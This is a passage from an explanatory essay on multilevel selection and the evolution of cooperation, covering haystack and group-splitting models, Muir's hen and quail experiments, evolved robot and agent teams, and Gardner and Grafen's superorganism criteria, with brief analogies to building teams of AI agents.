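On that assumption, every haystack contains only one type when the mice leave. If a share p of them are docile and all mate at random, both founders of a new haystack are docile with probability p². Let an all-docile haystack produce k mice for every one that any other haystack produces. Docile mice then make up kp²/(kp² + 1 − p²) of the next generation. This is more than p only if

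k > 1 + 1/p.

For docility to spread when half the mice are docile, all-docile haystacks have to produce more than three times as many mice as the others. When a tenth are docile, they have to produce eleven times as many, and a new mutation for docility could not spread at all. When nearly all are docile, they still have to produce twice as many. *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks* (Taylor and Wilson, 1988) reports the same twofold advantage for Maynard Smith's model.

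In Wilson's revised model, b and c determine how fast selfish mice take over. In an example from a 2022 instalment of the ProSocial World series, a haystack starts with one altruistic gene in four, and after ten generations 8% of its genes are still altruistic. It also produces 40% more mice than a wholly selfish haystack. Wilson reports that altruism can evolve in the model at reasonable values of b and c, even when it starts out rare.

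The numbers in the illustration would not be enough for that. When altruism is rare, an altruistic gene is almost always the only one among the four copies that found its haystack. It ends up with 8% of the haystack's output of 1.4, or 0.11, while each founding gene in an all-selfish haystack gets a quarter of an output of 1, or 0.25. To match that, the altruistic gene would need about 18% of its haystack's output. Group selection can therefore work in haystacks without the extreme assumption, but only if the altruists' share within them falls slowly enough.

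Taylor and Wilson calculated the relatedness, r, of the mice in a haystack when they leave, which determines whether helping at that stage can spread. If the founder's own offspring leave at once, the mice are siblings, r is 1/2 and b must exceed twice c. Staying longer raises r, because some founding genes leave more copies than others by chance until only one remains. In a haystack that always holds 20 mice, r reaches 0.66 after ten generations and 0.96 after eighty. In a haystack whose population keeps growing, chance matters less and r settles at about 0.55. Mating before leaving also raises r. With five mice in the founder's brood and one further generation, the ratio of b to c that altruism needs falls from 1.8 to 1.4 if half the females mate before leaving.

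These values of r assume very weak selection. If selection is strong, selfish mice take over mixed haystacks before chance can make many of them uniformly altruistic. Isolation makes groups differ more, but it also gives defectors more time to take over mixed groups.

For altruism to spread, haystacks with more altruists must also send out more mice. Taylor and Wilson point out that if every haystack fills to the same maximum, helping affects which mice leave but not how many, and altruism could hardly spread unless the group were completely inbred. A developer who copies the same number of agents from every team creates the same obstacle.

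Altruists can take over very small groups by luck. Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) simulated microbes in *The role of the ecological scaffold*, where altruists consume nutrients 2% more slowly than selfish cells but lower everyone's death rate. When nutrients were plentiful, a single altruistic mutant took over a selfish population in about 0.004% of runs. With a tenth of the nutrients, a selfish population averaged 16 cells, and the mutant took over in 4.4% of runs. A mutant without the 2% slowdown took over in 5.8%.

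A selfish mutant took over an altruistic population in 1.6% of runs, and altruistic populations produced more mutants because they were larger. A single population therefore kept switching back to selfishness. Altruism could persist when the environment also divided the microbes into many groups and occasionally mixed them.

Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli (2021), in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, describe a dilemma for communities of microbes whose species depend on one another. Small offspring groups keep cheats from building up, but they are also unlikely to contain every species the community needs. Similarly, a developer who restarts an AI team from one or two of its members could lose a skill that only another member had.

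### Splitting, extinction and migration

Groups can also multiply by splitting, with each half inheriting the make-up of the whole. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model of this in 2006. In *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process* (2007), Lehmann, Keller and colleagues set out the model's assumptions and derived its main result in a different way.

At each step, one individual reproduces, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to be the one. A cooperator pays c, and the other members of its group share a benefit of b. When a group reaches N members, it either splits in two, with probability q, or loses a random member. Each split eliminates a random group from the population, so the number of groups, G, stays constant. A newborn moves to another group with probability λ. The model assumes that splitting and migration are rare and that selection is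 weak. If there are also many groups and each is large, a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect when

b/c > 1 + N/G + λ/q.

A rough derivation explains the first two terms. Splitting and migration are so rare that one type takes over a group before either happens. The cooperator's descendants must therefore take over their own group, and then that group's descendants must replace all the other groups. Within the group, cooperators have a disadvantage of about c, which lowers their chance of taking over in proportion to c × N, because a larger group takes more steps to take over. Between groups, a group of cooperators has an advantage of b − c, which raises its chance of replacing the others in proportion to (b − c) × G. The gain exceeds the loss if (b − c) × G > c × N, or equivalently b/c > 1 + N/G.

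The last term, λ/q, is the number of migrants per split. Migration hurts cooperation because a defector that enters a cooperative group is more likely to take it over than a cooperator is to take over a selfish group.

Many small groups are much better for cooperation than a few large ones. If 2,000 agents form 100 groups of 20, b has to exceed 1.2 times c without migration and 2.2 times c with one migrant per split. If they form 20 groups of 100, the thresholds rise to about 6 and 7 times c.

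If cooperators replace all the defectors, nothing in the model would suppress a new defector. It would still do better than its neighbours and could take over its group.

Lehmann and colleagues derived exactly the same condition from kin selection theory, although Traulsen and Nowak had presented their process as different from kin selection. In the derivation, relatedness is 1 because every group is uniform by the time it splits or exchanges members. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the spread of helping to the fact that a new group can replace any other group in the population, so relatives don't mainly replace one another. *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes that existing models of group selection all share this assumption. If groups replaced only their neighbours, and neighbouring groups had often split from the same parent, cooperative groups would frequently replace one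 another and lose much of their advantage.

Migration is less damaging when the benefit of cooperation rises steeply with the number of cooperators. In the model in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), altruists make large gains when several are in the same group. Even if altruists are rare, chance brings several together in some groups, and these groups do well enough for altruism to spread.

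### Groups as settings and groups as parents

*A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains that a group's fitness is the number of individuals it produces under multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), and the number of offspring groups it produces under multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). The haystack model is a case of MLS1 because its groups dissolve in every cycle and only the mice leave offspring. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups produce new groups, which makes it a case of MLS2.

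For example, a team that grows from four agents to eight has doubled under MLS1, but under MLS2 it has no offspring until it splits or someone founds another team from it.

The claim that a group reproduces as a unit is a claim about MLS2. It requires identifiable parent and offspring groups, and for selection to have a lasting effect, the offspring must resemble their parents. A developer meets these requirements by starting new teams from an entire successful team, including its roles, prompts and shared files. Mixing members of high-scoring teams into new teams does not meet them, even though the developer uses team scores to choose which agents to copy.

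*A coarse-graining account of individuality* describes an influential view that new kinds of individual, such as multicellular organisms, emerge when MLS2 replaces MLS1. But groups can reproduce as units while their members continue to compete.

### Colonies that fall to defectors

In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, Hermsen (2022) built a simulation that starts without groups. Individuals move slowly across a surface, reproduce and die. Each has a level of altruism, which lowers its own reproduction rate and raises that of others nearby. Individuals also compete for resources, over four times the distance at which their altruism helps others. All begin as defectors, which can survive without altruists.

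Small mutations then introduce some altruism. Places with more altruists become denser because help speeds up reproduction, while competition thins the population around them. The population gathers into regularly spaced colonies that grow and split in two. Altruism reached appreciable levels only at settings where colonies could form, although colonies also depend on altruism. The process starts because chance occasionally produces a colony altruistic enough to split.

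No colony stays altruistic. Defectors arise by mutation or arrive from a neighbouring colony, and they multiply at the altruists' expense. As altruism declines, the colony thins out, and denser neighbours crowd it to extinction. A neighbouring colony then grows into the gap and splits. Sometimes it absorbs a few surviving defectors, and then it soon declines too.

Hermsen measured selection as both MLS1 and MLS2 in a version of the model with one spatial dimension. The measurements cover 1,000 intervals of 80 generations each, during which the average level of altruism was steady. The table gives the average effect per interval on the level of altruism, in ten-thousandths. An individual with a level of one ten-thousandth gives up 0.01% of its reproduction rate.

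| Method | Selection between colonies | Change inside colonies |
|---|---|---|
| MLS1, counting individuals | +4.2 | −3.8 |
| MLS2, counting colonies | +4.7 | −4.6 |

Selection within colonies worked against altruism in 97.6% of the intervals, while selection between colonies favoured it in 98.7%. Altruistic colonies split more often and died less often, and their better survival contributed about twice as much to their success as their more frequent splitting.

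Defection was therefore outweighed while mutation kept producing new defectors. When Hermsen stopped mutation after 80,000 generations, the remaining defectors soon disappeared. Splitting and replacement can clear defectors from a population, but they don't prevent new ones from spreading inside a colony. Hermsen accepts that the colonies are units of selection, but doesn't accept that they are adapted units because so much evolution continues within them.

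### Hens, quail and beetles

Breeders can impose selection between groups directly. In his best-known experiment with hens, reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, William Muir housed the offspring of each cock together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*.

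The share of hens that died within the year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Yearly output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen placed in a cage. Most of the increase came from longer survival, which doubled from an average of 169 days to 348. The laying rate rose by less than a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days.

Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* that scoring whole groups accounts for the harm hens do by pecking and cannibalising one another. When a hen attacks her cage-mates, the eggs they would have laid are lost from the cage's total but not from her own count.

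Muir's experiment scored hens by cage, but the next generation inherited the birds' genes, not a cage's particular set of hens. A companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), describes the birds as selected on how their relatives performed as a group. The cages therefore affected which families bred, as in MLS1, but did not reproduce as groups.

Lethal aggression almost vanished. Mortality in the shared cages fell to about 9.1%, the rate among unselected hens housed alone, which had no cage-mates to kill them. Milder defection, such as taking more than a fair share of food, could have continued without affecting the death rate.

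The published figures compare the cage-selected line with an unselected line in single-bird cages. They show that selecting by cage worked, but not how much better it was than selecting individual hens. Accounts of the experiment, such as Wilson's in the ProSocial World series, often compare the cage-selected line with one bred from the best layer in each cage.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises a closer comparison, made in Japanese quail. The breeders restricted access to food and selected two lines for weight at six weeks. In one line, they counted only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effect on its cage-mates' weight. After 23 cycles of selection, the birds in the first line were no heavier, and mortality had risen by an average of 0.32 deaths per hatch. In the other line, weight rose by 0.52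 grams per hatch. Selection for a bird's own growth had made the birds more harmful to their cage-mates, which cancelled out the gain.

Muir's hens were caged with their relatives, so group scoring and family ties worked together. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) varied the family ties by applying multilevel selection to quail housed either with kin or in random groups. Mortality was 6.6% with kin and 8.5% in random groups, and weight increased ten times as fast with kin. The condition r × b > c would suggest this result, since more of the variation lies between groups when relatives are housed together. Defection declined in this experiment too, but birds still died in both kinds of group.

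Random groups can still respond strongly to selection. Michael Wade selected randomly formed groups of flour beetles for either larger or smaller populations. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that group selection succeeded in both directions, while selection of individuals did not. The same review describes Goodnight's experiment with cress plants, in which leaf area responded to selection of groups but not of individuals. In both experiments, a group's score depended on how its members affected one another, and selecting individuals by their own performance missed those effects.

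Wade counted the beetles in each group and bred from the groups with the highest or lowest numbers. The experiment shows that group selection increases whatever trait raises a group's score, whether or not the trait is cooperative. In the line Wade selected for small populations, that was a trait that kept numbers down. Wade did not track defection, so the experiment cannot show whether any disappeared.

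### Robots and simulated agents

With artificial agents, an experimenter can also set exactly how alike the members of a group are. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated robots that foraged in teams. The robots in a team had either identical or different control rules, and the researchers chose which rules to copy by either individual or team performance. The best of the four combinations depended on how much cooperation the task required. When helping lowered the helper's own performance, teams of identical robots did best.

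If all the robots in a team have the same rules, relatedness is 1 and, as with ReMA's two agents, an idle member cannot displace a diligent one. In a mixed team, scoring the team as a whole removes the reward for exploiting team-mates, but an idle robot on a good team is still copied with the rest. Selection acts against idleness only if idle robots usually lower their teams' scores enough.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave each agent two neural networks. One chose the agent's actions, learned during play, and was copied according to that agent's own score. The other determined what the agent found rewarding. Cooperation emerged, even among randomly chosen partners, when all players in a game had the same reward network but different action networks, and the reward network was copied according to the group's total score. Selection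 inside a group could not favour a greedier reward network, because every player had the same one. It could still favour action networks that exploited other players, so defection remained possible.

Identical agents can work badly together even though none of them gains by defecting. Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, evolved a simple neural network to steer a single agent towards a chemical trail. Every ten generations, they made 1,024 copies of the best network and put them together, each laying its own trail. They measured how the group performed, but selected agents only on how well they did alone.

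In a representative run, the group collected the most chemical around generation 500, when its members gathered in stationary clusters. Later the clusters began to drift and the group collected less, although the single agent still scored well alone. Across ten runs, agents that performed equally well alone formed groups that performed very differently. Removing competition inside a group is therefore not enough to adapt its members to working together, and the group's success must also affect what gets copied.

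Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, selected at both levels. Their agents are discs that move around a plane in groups of up to 50. A disc brings new resources into the group by grazing, which it can do only while moving more slowly than the group's average. The slower it is relative to that average, the more it gains. If every disc stands still, none is slower than average, so none can graze. When discs overlap, the richer one gives resources to the poorer, which only moves resources around within the group.

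All discs in a group share a basic controller and a mutation rule, which is a small network that determines how offspring differ from their parents. Each disc also has its own connections inside the controller. A disc that stays well supplied for long enough produces an offspring, which inherits these connections with changes, and a disc that runs low for too long dies. The researchers tested groups in batches of 50, scoring each group on the resources its discs grazed minus the energy they spent, plus a small bonus for long-lived members. An optimisation algorithm used the best-scoring groups to generate the shared controllers and mutation rules for the next batch, and repeated this for 2,000 generations of groups.

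The resulting groups sustained themselves by both grazing and exchange. Individual discs switched between the two, but the proportion doing each stayed roughly constant in a mature group. Most of the success came from the shared controller. Groups with a random controller gathered almost nothing. Replacing the evolved mutation rule with random noise slowed a group only slightly. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not test a controller selected on individual scores, so the experiment cannot show how much of the success depended on scoring the group.

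Groups also started over in each trial. The algorithm passed on the shared parts but gave the founding discs random connections. Any exploitative habit that evolved in the discs' own connections therefore ended with the trial, while a tendency that came from the shared controller could persist. Hermsen's colonies, by contrast, passed defectors on to their offspring when they split.

Chaturvedi and colleagues measured how discs obtained resources, not whether they defected. Exchange became more common over the generations, although the group score did not reward it directly. A disc that relies on exchange takes a share of what others have grazed without adding to it, which looks like free-riding. Exchange may still help the group, because it can keep poorer discs alive until they graze again.

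Free-riders can be useful in other models as well. *Beneficial laggards* studies tasks that need a certain number of contributors and gain little from more, so selection at both levels can settle on a stable mixture of cooperators and free-riders. A member that holds back an unneeded contribution benefits without harming the group, so it is free-riding but not defecting. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* describes conditions in which cooperators cannot survive in the long run without cheaters. An experimenter could test whether the discs that live by exchange are defecting by switching off exchange in a mature group and measuring whether the group then gathers more or less.

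## What ends competition inside a group, and when the group counts as one organism

In Hermsen's simulation, defectors kept taking over colonies from within even while selection between colonies maintained altruism. The cells of an animal's body rarely compete in this way. In the Price equation, selection within a group is variance times slope, so it disappears if either is zero. The variance is zero if the members have no heritable differences, and the slope is zero if they differ but cannot use the differences to leave more copies than their group-mates.

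This example uses the earlier values of w₀ = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, with half of a large population cooperating in groups of 20.

| How the groups work | Cooperators after one round |
|---|---|
| Random members compete freely | 39.4% |
| Random members all leave their group's average number of copies | 51.3% |
| All members of a group are identical | 75% |

When every member of a group has the same fitness, the group average w₀ + (b − c)Z, cooperation spreads whenever b is greater than c, however large the group. It spreads slowly in random groups of 20, because they differ little from one another. If the members of each group are identical, all the variation is between groups, and cooperation spreads 20 times as fast.

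Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, identifies repression of competition and kin selection as the two major forces behind cooperation in the history of life. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, find mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour at every level, from genes to societies, and note that many are hard to detect.

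### Founding a group from a single cell

An animal's body grows from one fertilised egg, whose daughter cells stay together and all inherit the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the eggs or sperm carry the same genes, so these are passed on just as well as if the liver cell itself had reproduced. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, concludes that conflict between cells played no part in the origin of multicellular life. The earliest bodies had so few cells that mutations rarely made the cells differ from one another.

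Biologists call this narrow starting point a bottleneck. A single cell that divides by copying itself gives all its descendants the same genes, whereas the founder of one of Maynard Smith's haystacks could bring both the docile and the aggressive gene. The bottleneck also increases the differences between groups. If an egg carries a mutation, every cell of the resulting body inherits it, so the mutation succeeds or fails with that body.

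The bottleneck removes defectors once a generation, but it does not stop new ones from arising as the body grows. Building a body of a trillion cells takes about a trillion cell divisions, so even very rare copying errors happen many times. A mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours can multiply at the body's expense, which is how cancer develops. Bourke explains that the mutations driving a cancer are not in the body's eggs or sperm, so their success does not depend on the body's reproduction. Most cancers die with the body, and the next generation starts without them.

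Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. Bourke describes Reeve and Jeanne's hypothesis for why. If one line of cells mutates less than the others, the rest of the body is on average more closely related to that line than to any other, so the other cells lose least if that line reproduces.

Asexual reproduction does not end competition inside a group that can contain more than one lineage, because it copies cheats as faithfully as workers. In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, all females reproduce asexually and normally share the work. Yet *Cancer*, an article that compares tumours with other kinds of cheating, reports a cheating lineage of these ants that lays more eggs and does little of the work.

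### Colonies with sterile workers

Workers in an insect colony usually differ genetically, but if only the queen reproduces, no worker can turn an advantage over another worker into more offspring. Biologists call this arrangement a reproductive division of labour.

Bourke traces its origin to families founded by a female who mates with only one male. Relatedness measures how likely one individual is to share a given gene of another's through recent common descent. A daughter in such a family is related by 1/2 to her own offspring and, on average, by 1/2 to her siblings. By Hamilton's rule, staying to help therefore spreads if it adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up.

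Two further steps towards a permanent worker caste cause more conflict. A larva that develops into a worker lets a sister become a queen instead, and that sister's offspring are related to the larva by only 1/4 or 3/8, depending on the species. An adult worker may also still be able to mate and replace her mother as queen. She would then raise offspring instead of equally related siblings, but the old queen would get grandoffspring instead of offspring, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. In a clone all these relatedness values are 1, so neither conflict arises. In a family, the conflict over what a larva becomes may often have no effect, because the queen or the adult workers can control its development. The conflict over replacing the queen is between adults, and Bourke argues that it had to be resolved before the transition to a permanent worker caste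 could be completed.

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma gives conflict a much smaller role. Boomsma argues that permanent workers evolved only in families that were already closed to outside mates. Helpers in these families were equally related to siblings and to offspring, and nobody could replace the queen. Bourke doubts that closure always came first. Worker bumblebees still have the organ for storing sperm, and workers in most ant species still have ovaries, which suggests that workers lost the ability to reproduce gradually.

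Many worker bees, ants and wasps can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In the Cape honeybee, workers' unfertilised eggs develop into females. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* describes how these workers enter the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, activate their ovaries and produce a queen's scent. The host queen disappears and the colony eventually dies. Beekeepers in South Africa have lost thousands of colonies a year to these bees since 1990. All the parasites in that subspecies' range descend from a single worker, so the members of a clone can cooperate with one another and still destroy the group they live in.

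Even fully sterile workers may be in conflict with the queen. In bees, ants and wasps, a worker is related by 3/4 to a full sister but only by 1/4 to a brother, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Workers can therefore gain by raising more females than is best for the queen.

### Giving every chromosome an equal chance

Animals carry two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two in each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on. Since neither copy can improve its chance at the other's expense, each can be passed on more often only if the whole animal has more offspring, however many genes the two differ in. Frank suggests that Egbert Leigh, writing about meiosis in 1971, was the first to understand a biological problem as repression of competition.

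Some genes get into more than half of their carrier's eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive. For example, a rare chromosome that gets into 90% of its carrier's sperm leaves 1.8 times as many copies per offspring as one that gets into half. It therefore spreads unless it reduces its carrier's number of offspring by more than 44%. Selection on the rest of the genome favours genes that restore equal transmission, because they also leave fewer copies when the carrier has fewer offspring and don't benefit from the drive.

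### Policing workers' eggs

In a honeybee colony, workers find and eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. A worker therefore gains almost nothing by laying an egg, although workers still differ from one another and some still try.

Relatedness is one explanation for why workers remove each other's eggs. A worker has a relatedness of 1/4 to her brothers, the queen's sons. If the queen has mated with n males who father equal numbers of workers, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages 1/8 + 1/(4n). With one mate this is 3/8, so she gains more by leaving another worker's egg alone. With ten mates it is 0.15, so she gains by replacing a nephew with a brother. Her relatedness to nephews and brothers is equal when the queen has two mates, and honeybee queens mate with ten or more males.

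*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers have largely ignored another explanation: workers who lay eggs do less work for the colony. If the colony loses enough labour this way, selection can favour policing even when the queen has mated only once.

An experiment with the Florida carpenter ant shows that relatedness alone cannot explain why workers destroy worker-laid eggs. According to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, workers from large colonies destroyed these eggs while workers from young colonies left them alone, although relatedness stays the same as a colony grows. Harm to the colony does not explain the difference either, because workers' reproduction is most harmful in young colonies. Workers in young colonies may leave the eggs alone because workers there seem not to lay any.

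Policing and relatedness can partly substitute for each other. Frank (1996) found in a mathematical model that policing spreads more readily when relatedness in the group is low. Unrelated members benefit greatly from policing because it ends conflicts that waste the group's resources, and identical members have no such conflicts.

Policing is never perfect. Among honeybees, about one male in a thousand is still a worker's son.

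### Punishment

Egg policing destroys what the defector produces, while punishment imposes a loss on the defector. Some plants, for example, get nitrogen from bacteria in their roots. *Sharing the sandbox* explains that when the bacteria supply too little, the plant reduces their oxygen and nutrients. Bacteria that contribute less therefore grow less.

In the fitness formula, a defector saves c copies. If it has a chance d of being caught and then loses f copies, defection becomes a disadvantage within the group when d × f exceeds c. If c = 1 and half of all defectors are caught, the penalty must be more than two copies.

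But whoever punishes loses something by doing it. A plant keeps the nitrogen it gains from its sanctions, whereas Wilson argued that in a group of equals, punishers do worse than members who leave the punishing to others. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, call this the second-order free-rider problem and add that many organisms cannot tell which of their partners are contributing less.

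Specialised enforcers create a different danger, because anyone strong enough to punish defectors may also be strong enough to take resources from cooperators and give nothing back (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023, *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*). In the paper's model, enforcers have reputations and sanction colleagues who fail to punish. This arrangement works without a higher authority, but it depends on reliable information about what each enforcer has done.

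### Why suppression stays incomplete

Genes inside each cell can still compete when all the cells of a body are identical. For example, transposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new positions in the genome, and those that do so more often become more common even if they don't benefit the animal. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) reports that all organisms carry mobile genetic elements of some kind and have evolved ways of restraining them. Koonin concludes that when a new kind of collective evolves, selection among its parts is "partially suppressed but not eliminated".

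Koonin describes a model of early life that uses both routes to suppression. Simple protocells, which can already grow and divide, contain pieces of genetic material. Some copy themselves and help the protocell reproduce. Others are parasites that rely on the helpful pieces to copy them and only use up resources. If nothing limits how fast the pieces are copied, parasites multiply until the protocells containing them can no longer divide, and protocells without any genetic material outcompete the rest.

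The outcome reverses if each piece is copied only once per division of the protocell, because faster copying then brings no advantage. Chance also helps, because each division splits the pieces at random between two daughters. Some daughters receive no parasites, and their descendants take over until the surviving protocells contain only helpful pieces.

Suppressing conflict within a group may be harder than it looks from surviving organisms. Bourke warns that lineages that failed to control internal conflict would have died out, leaving biologists only the others to study.

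### Groups that selection adapts as a whole

The mechanisms above suppress defection. Whether the group is then an adapted unit is a separate question, which *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) answers mathematically. The paper defines group adaptation as selection shaping the group as if for a purpose.

Gardner and Grafen define that purpose using an optimization program, a device from economics that consists of a set of possible strategies and a measure of how well each one achieves a goal. They treat each group as an agent whose strategy is its phenotype, meaning its structure and behaviour, and whose goal is to maximise the group's expected number of offspring. They call this the "group as maximizing agent" analogy. A group is optimal if no possible phenotype would give it more expected offspring.

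Nothing so far shows that real groups behave like such agents. The analogy is justified only if we can predict what selection will do from how well each group achieves the goal alone. Gardner and Grafen broke this condition down into six correspondences and checked each for three kinds of population. In the table, "competition repressed" means that members of a group may differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring.

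| Correspondence | Identical members | Competition repressed | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. If all groups are optimal, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| II. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant spreads | Yes | Yes | No |
| III. If all groups fall equally short, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| IV. If all groups fall equally short, some rare new variant would spread | Yes | No | No |
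| V. If groups differ, a gene's expected change is its covariance with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| VI. If selection changes nothing and no new variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

Correspondences I and III cover when the population stays as it is, and II and IV cover whether a new variant could disturb it. V gives the direction and size of the change when groups differ. The inference in VI runs the other way. If selection can no longer change the population, then its groups are optimal.

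The earlier fitness formula shows why the correspondences fail when members can compete freely. If every group has 50% cooperators, cooperators leave 1.5 copies and defectors leave 2.5, so the cooperators' share falls to 37.5% in one round. By III, nothing should change, because all groups do equally well. If every group consists of 100 cooperators, which is the best a group can do, a lone defector still leaves 3.97 copies against a population average of about 3. By II, no variant should spread. In the two-group example, cooperators gained only one percentage point, but V requires the nine-point gain that group success alone predicts.

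When the members of a group are genetically identical, there is no selection within the group, and each member's genes determine what the whole group is like. A new genotype that produces a better group therefore does so wherever it appears, and it spreads.

Repressing competition also eliminates selection within groups, so I, II, III and V still hold. But a better group may need a combination of different members who may never meet. Suppose a pair of generalists leaves one copy of each member. A planner paired with a checker would leave three copies of each, but any other pair that includes a specialist leaves only half a copy of each. When specialists are rare, almost all of them are paired with generalists, so they die out. The population remains all generalists although a much better pair is possible, so IV fails, and VI fails as a result.

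Gardner and Grafen count a trait as a group adaptation if selection has shaped it for the group's success, even if a better trait is possible. They exclude traits that help the group but evolved for another reason, so they do not regard policing as a group adaptation. Policing has to suppress competition before selection can adapt the group as a whole, and honeybee workers police because it benefits their own relatives. Wilson and Wilson, by contrast, treat policing as evolving for the good of the group.

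Every real species has some selection within groups. Gardner and Grafen think the analogy is still useful where such selection is negligible for most traits, just as biologists regard animals as adapted although a few of their genes spread at the organism's expense. They also left open whether a different goal, some group version of inclusive fitness, could justify the analogy for more populations.

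### Colonies with a queen and workers

Biologists first used the word "superorganism" for insect colonies, but Gardner and Grafen's model did not treat queens and workers as separate classes. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) added these classes. Each colony in its model has one queen and a fixed number of workers, and only the queen reproduces. Her genes are therefore the only ones that reach the next generation, and all selection takes place between colonies.

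They considered three possibilities for whose genes determine the colony's phenotype:

- Under queen control, all six correspondences hold. The workers are in effect an extension of the queen's body, and the colony is no different mathematically from a single organism. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic, not as a realistic picture of a colony.
- Under worker control, all six hold again, but selection can act only if workers are related to the queen. The expected change in a worker trait is the effect of the workers' genes on colony success, multiplied by the relatedness between queen and workers and by the variance among queens. If the queen's workers were unrelated to her, a gene that made them more diligent could help her colony without reaching the next generation. Correspondence V would then still be true, but only because it would correctly predict no change.
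- Under shared control, selection can always act on the queen's contribution. It can act on the workers' contribution only if they are related to her.

High relatedness was needed to get workers to give up reproduction, and permanent worker castes seem to have arisen only in lineages whose queens mated once. After workers lose the ability to reproduce, relatedness can be very low as long as it is not zero, so a queen can mate with more males if that gives her a larger workforce. This helps explain why the queens of many species later evolved to mate with several males.

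The result requires completely sterile workers and a single queen. If workers lay eggs that survive, or if several queens share a colony, selection within the colony returns and all six correspondences fail. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that a single queen fully monopolises reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. Honeybee workers occasionally produce sons, so honeybees fall just outside the strict result, but they come close enough by Gardner and Grafen's practical standard.

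Twyman and Gardner also tested new variants by introducing whole colonies of a new type, as migration might, whereas Gardner and Grafen had introduced single individuals. They suggest that this change could restore correspondence IV for groups with repressed competition. In the example of planners and checkers, a specialist pair that arrived together would leave three copies per member. But if those copies then scattered and paired at random, nearly all would meet generalists and lose the advantage, so correspondence IV would continue to hold only if new groups inherited the whole combination.

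### Less demanding standards

Many biologists apply the word "organism" more freely. Wilson (1989) argued in *Levels of selection* that a unit becomes an organism to the degree that selection operates at its level. Similarly, Wilson and Sober held that selection between groups must predominate in a superorganism but need not be the only kind. Treating organisms as a matter of degree makes sense because groups never completely suppress competition among their members. Gardner and Grafen object that even a strong response to selection between groups is not enough to give a group traits that serve a common purpose.

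In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) grade groups by the cooperation and conflict among their parts, and call a group an organism if cooperation is near-unanimous. They survey living things and conclude that the parts need not be clones, grow from a single cell, touch one another or even belong to the same species. In *The social organism* (2010), they add that an organism must be more unified than any larger unit that contains it. Otherwise a liver, whose cells cooperate almost perfectly, would count as an organism.

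Boomsma uses a narrower standard, under which a colony becomes a superorganism only when its workers are irreversibly committed to their role early in development. Societies without this commitment do not qualify, however well their members cooperate.

These standards can disagree about the same group. In one example population, half of the colonies have 95% cooperators and half have 5%, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Selection between colonies contributes 0.405 and selection within them −0.0475, so selection between colonies is more than eight times as strong. The overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 68% in one round. A colony with 95% cooperators easily passes Wilson and Sober's test.

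The same colony fails Gardner and Grafen's test. Its defectors leave 3.85 copies each and its cooperators 2.85, so its share of cooperators falls from 95% to 93.4% in that round. Queller and Strassmann's two measures are cooperation and conflict. The colony has high cooperation, but whether one defector in twenty is too much conflict is a matter of judgement.

Now suppose that a lottery decides which members' copies survive, so that all have the same expected success. The members behave as before, so Queller and Strassmann could describe the colony's behaviour in the same way. But selection within the colony has stopped, and four of the six correspondences now hold. Gardner and Grafen's test concerns what selection will do to the members' behaviour, rather than how cooperative that behaviour is now. A newly formed clone whose members work together badly could likewise pass the test before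 evolving much cooperation.

*Contextual organismality* objects that most such standards treat a group as fixed, and recommends asking which conditions strengthen or dissolve its unity.

The following questions can be asked of any population, whatever its members are made of:

- What leaves copies: the members, parts of them, or the group as a whole?
- Do members of the same group differ in anything that their copies inherit?
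- Can a member leave more copies than its group-mates by exploiting them?
- If something prevents this, who bears the cost of enforcement, and what happens to defectors that escape it?
- Can defectors enter from outside, or pass from an old group into a new one?
- Do the traits of members that do the work reach the next generation, and can a successful combination of members be passed on intact?
- Does competition continue among the parts inside each member?

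## How training selects behaviour in teams of AI agents

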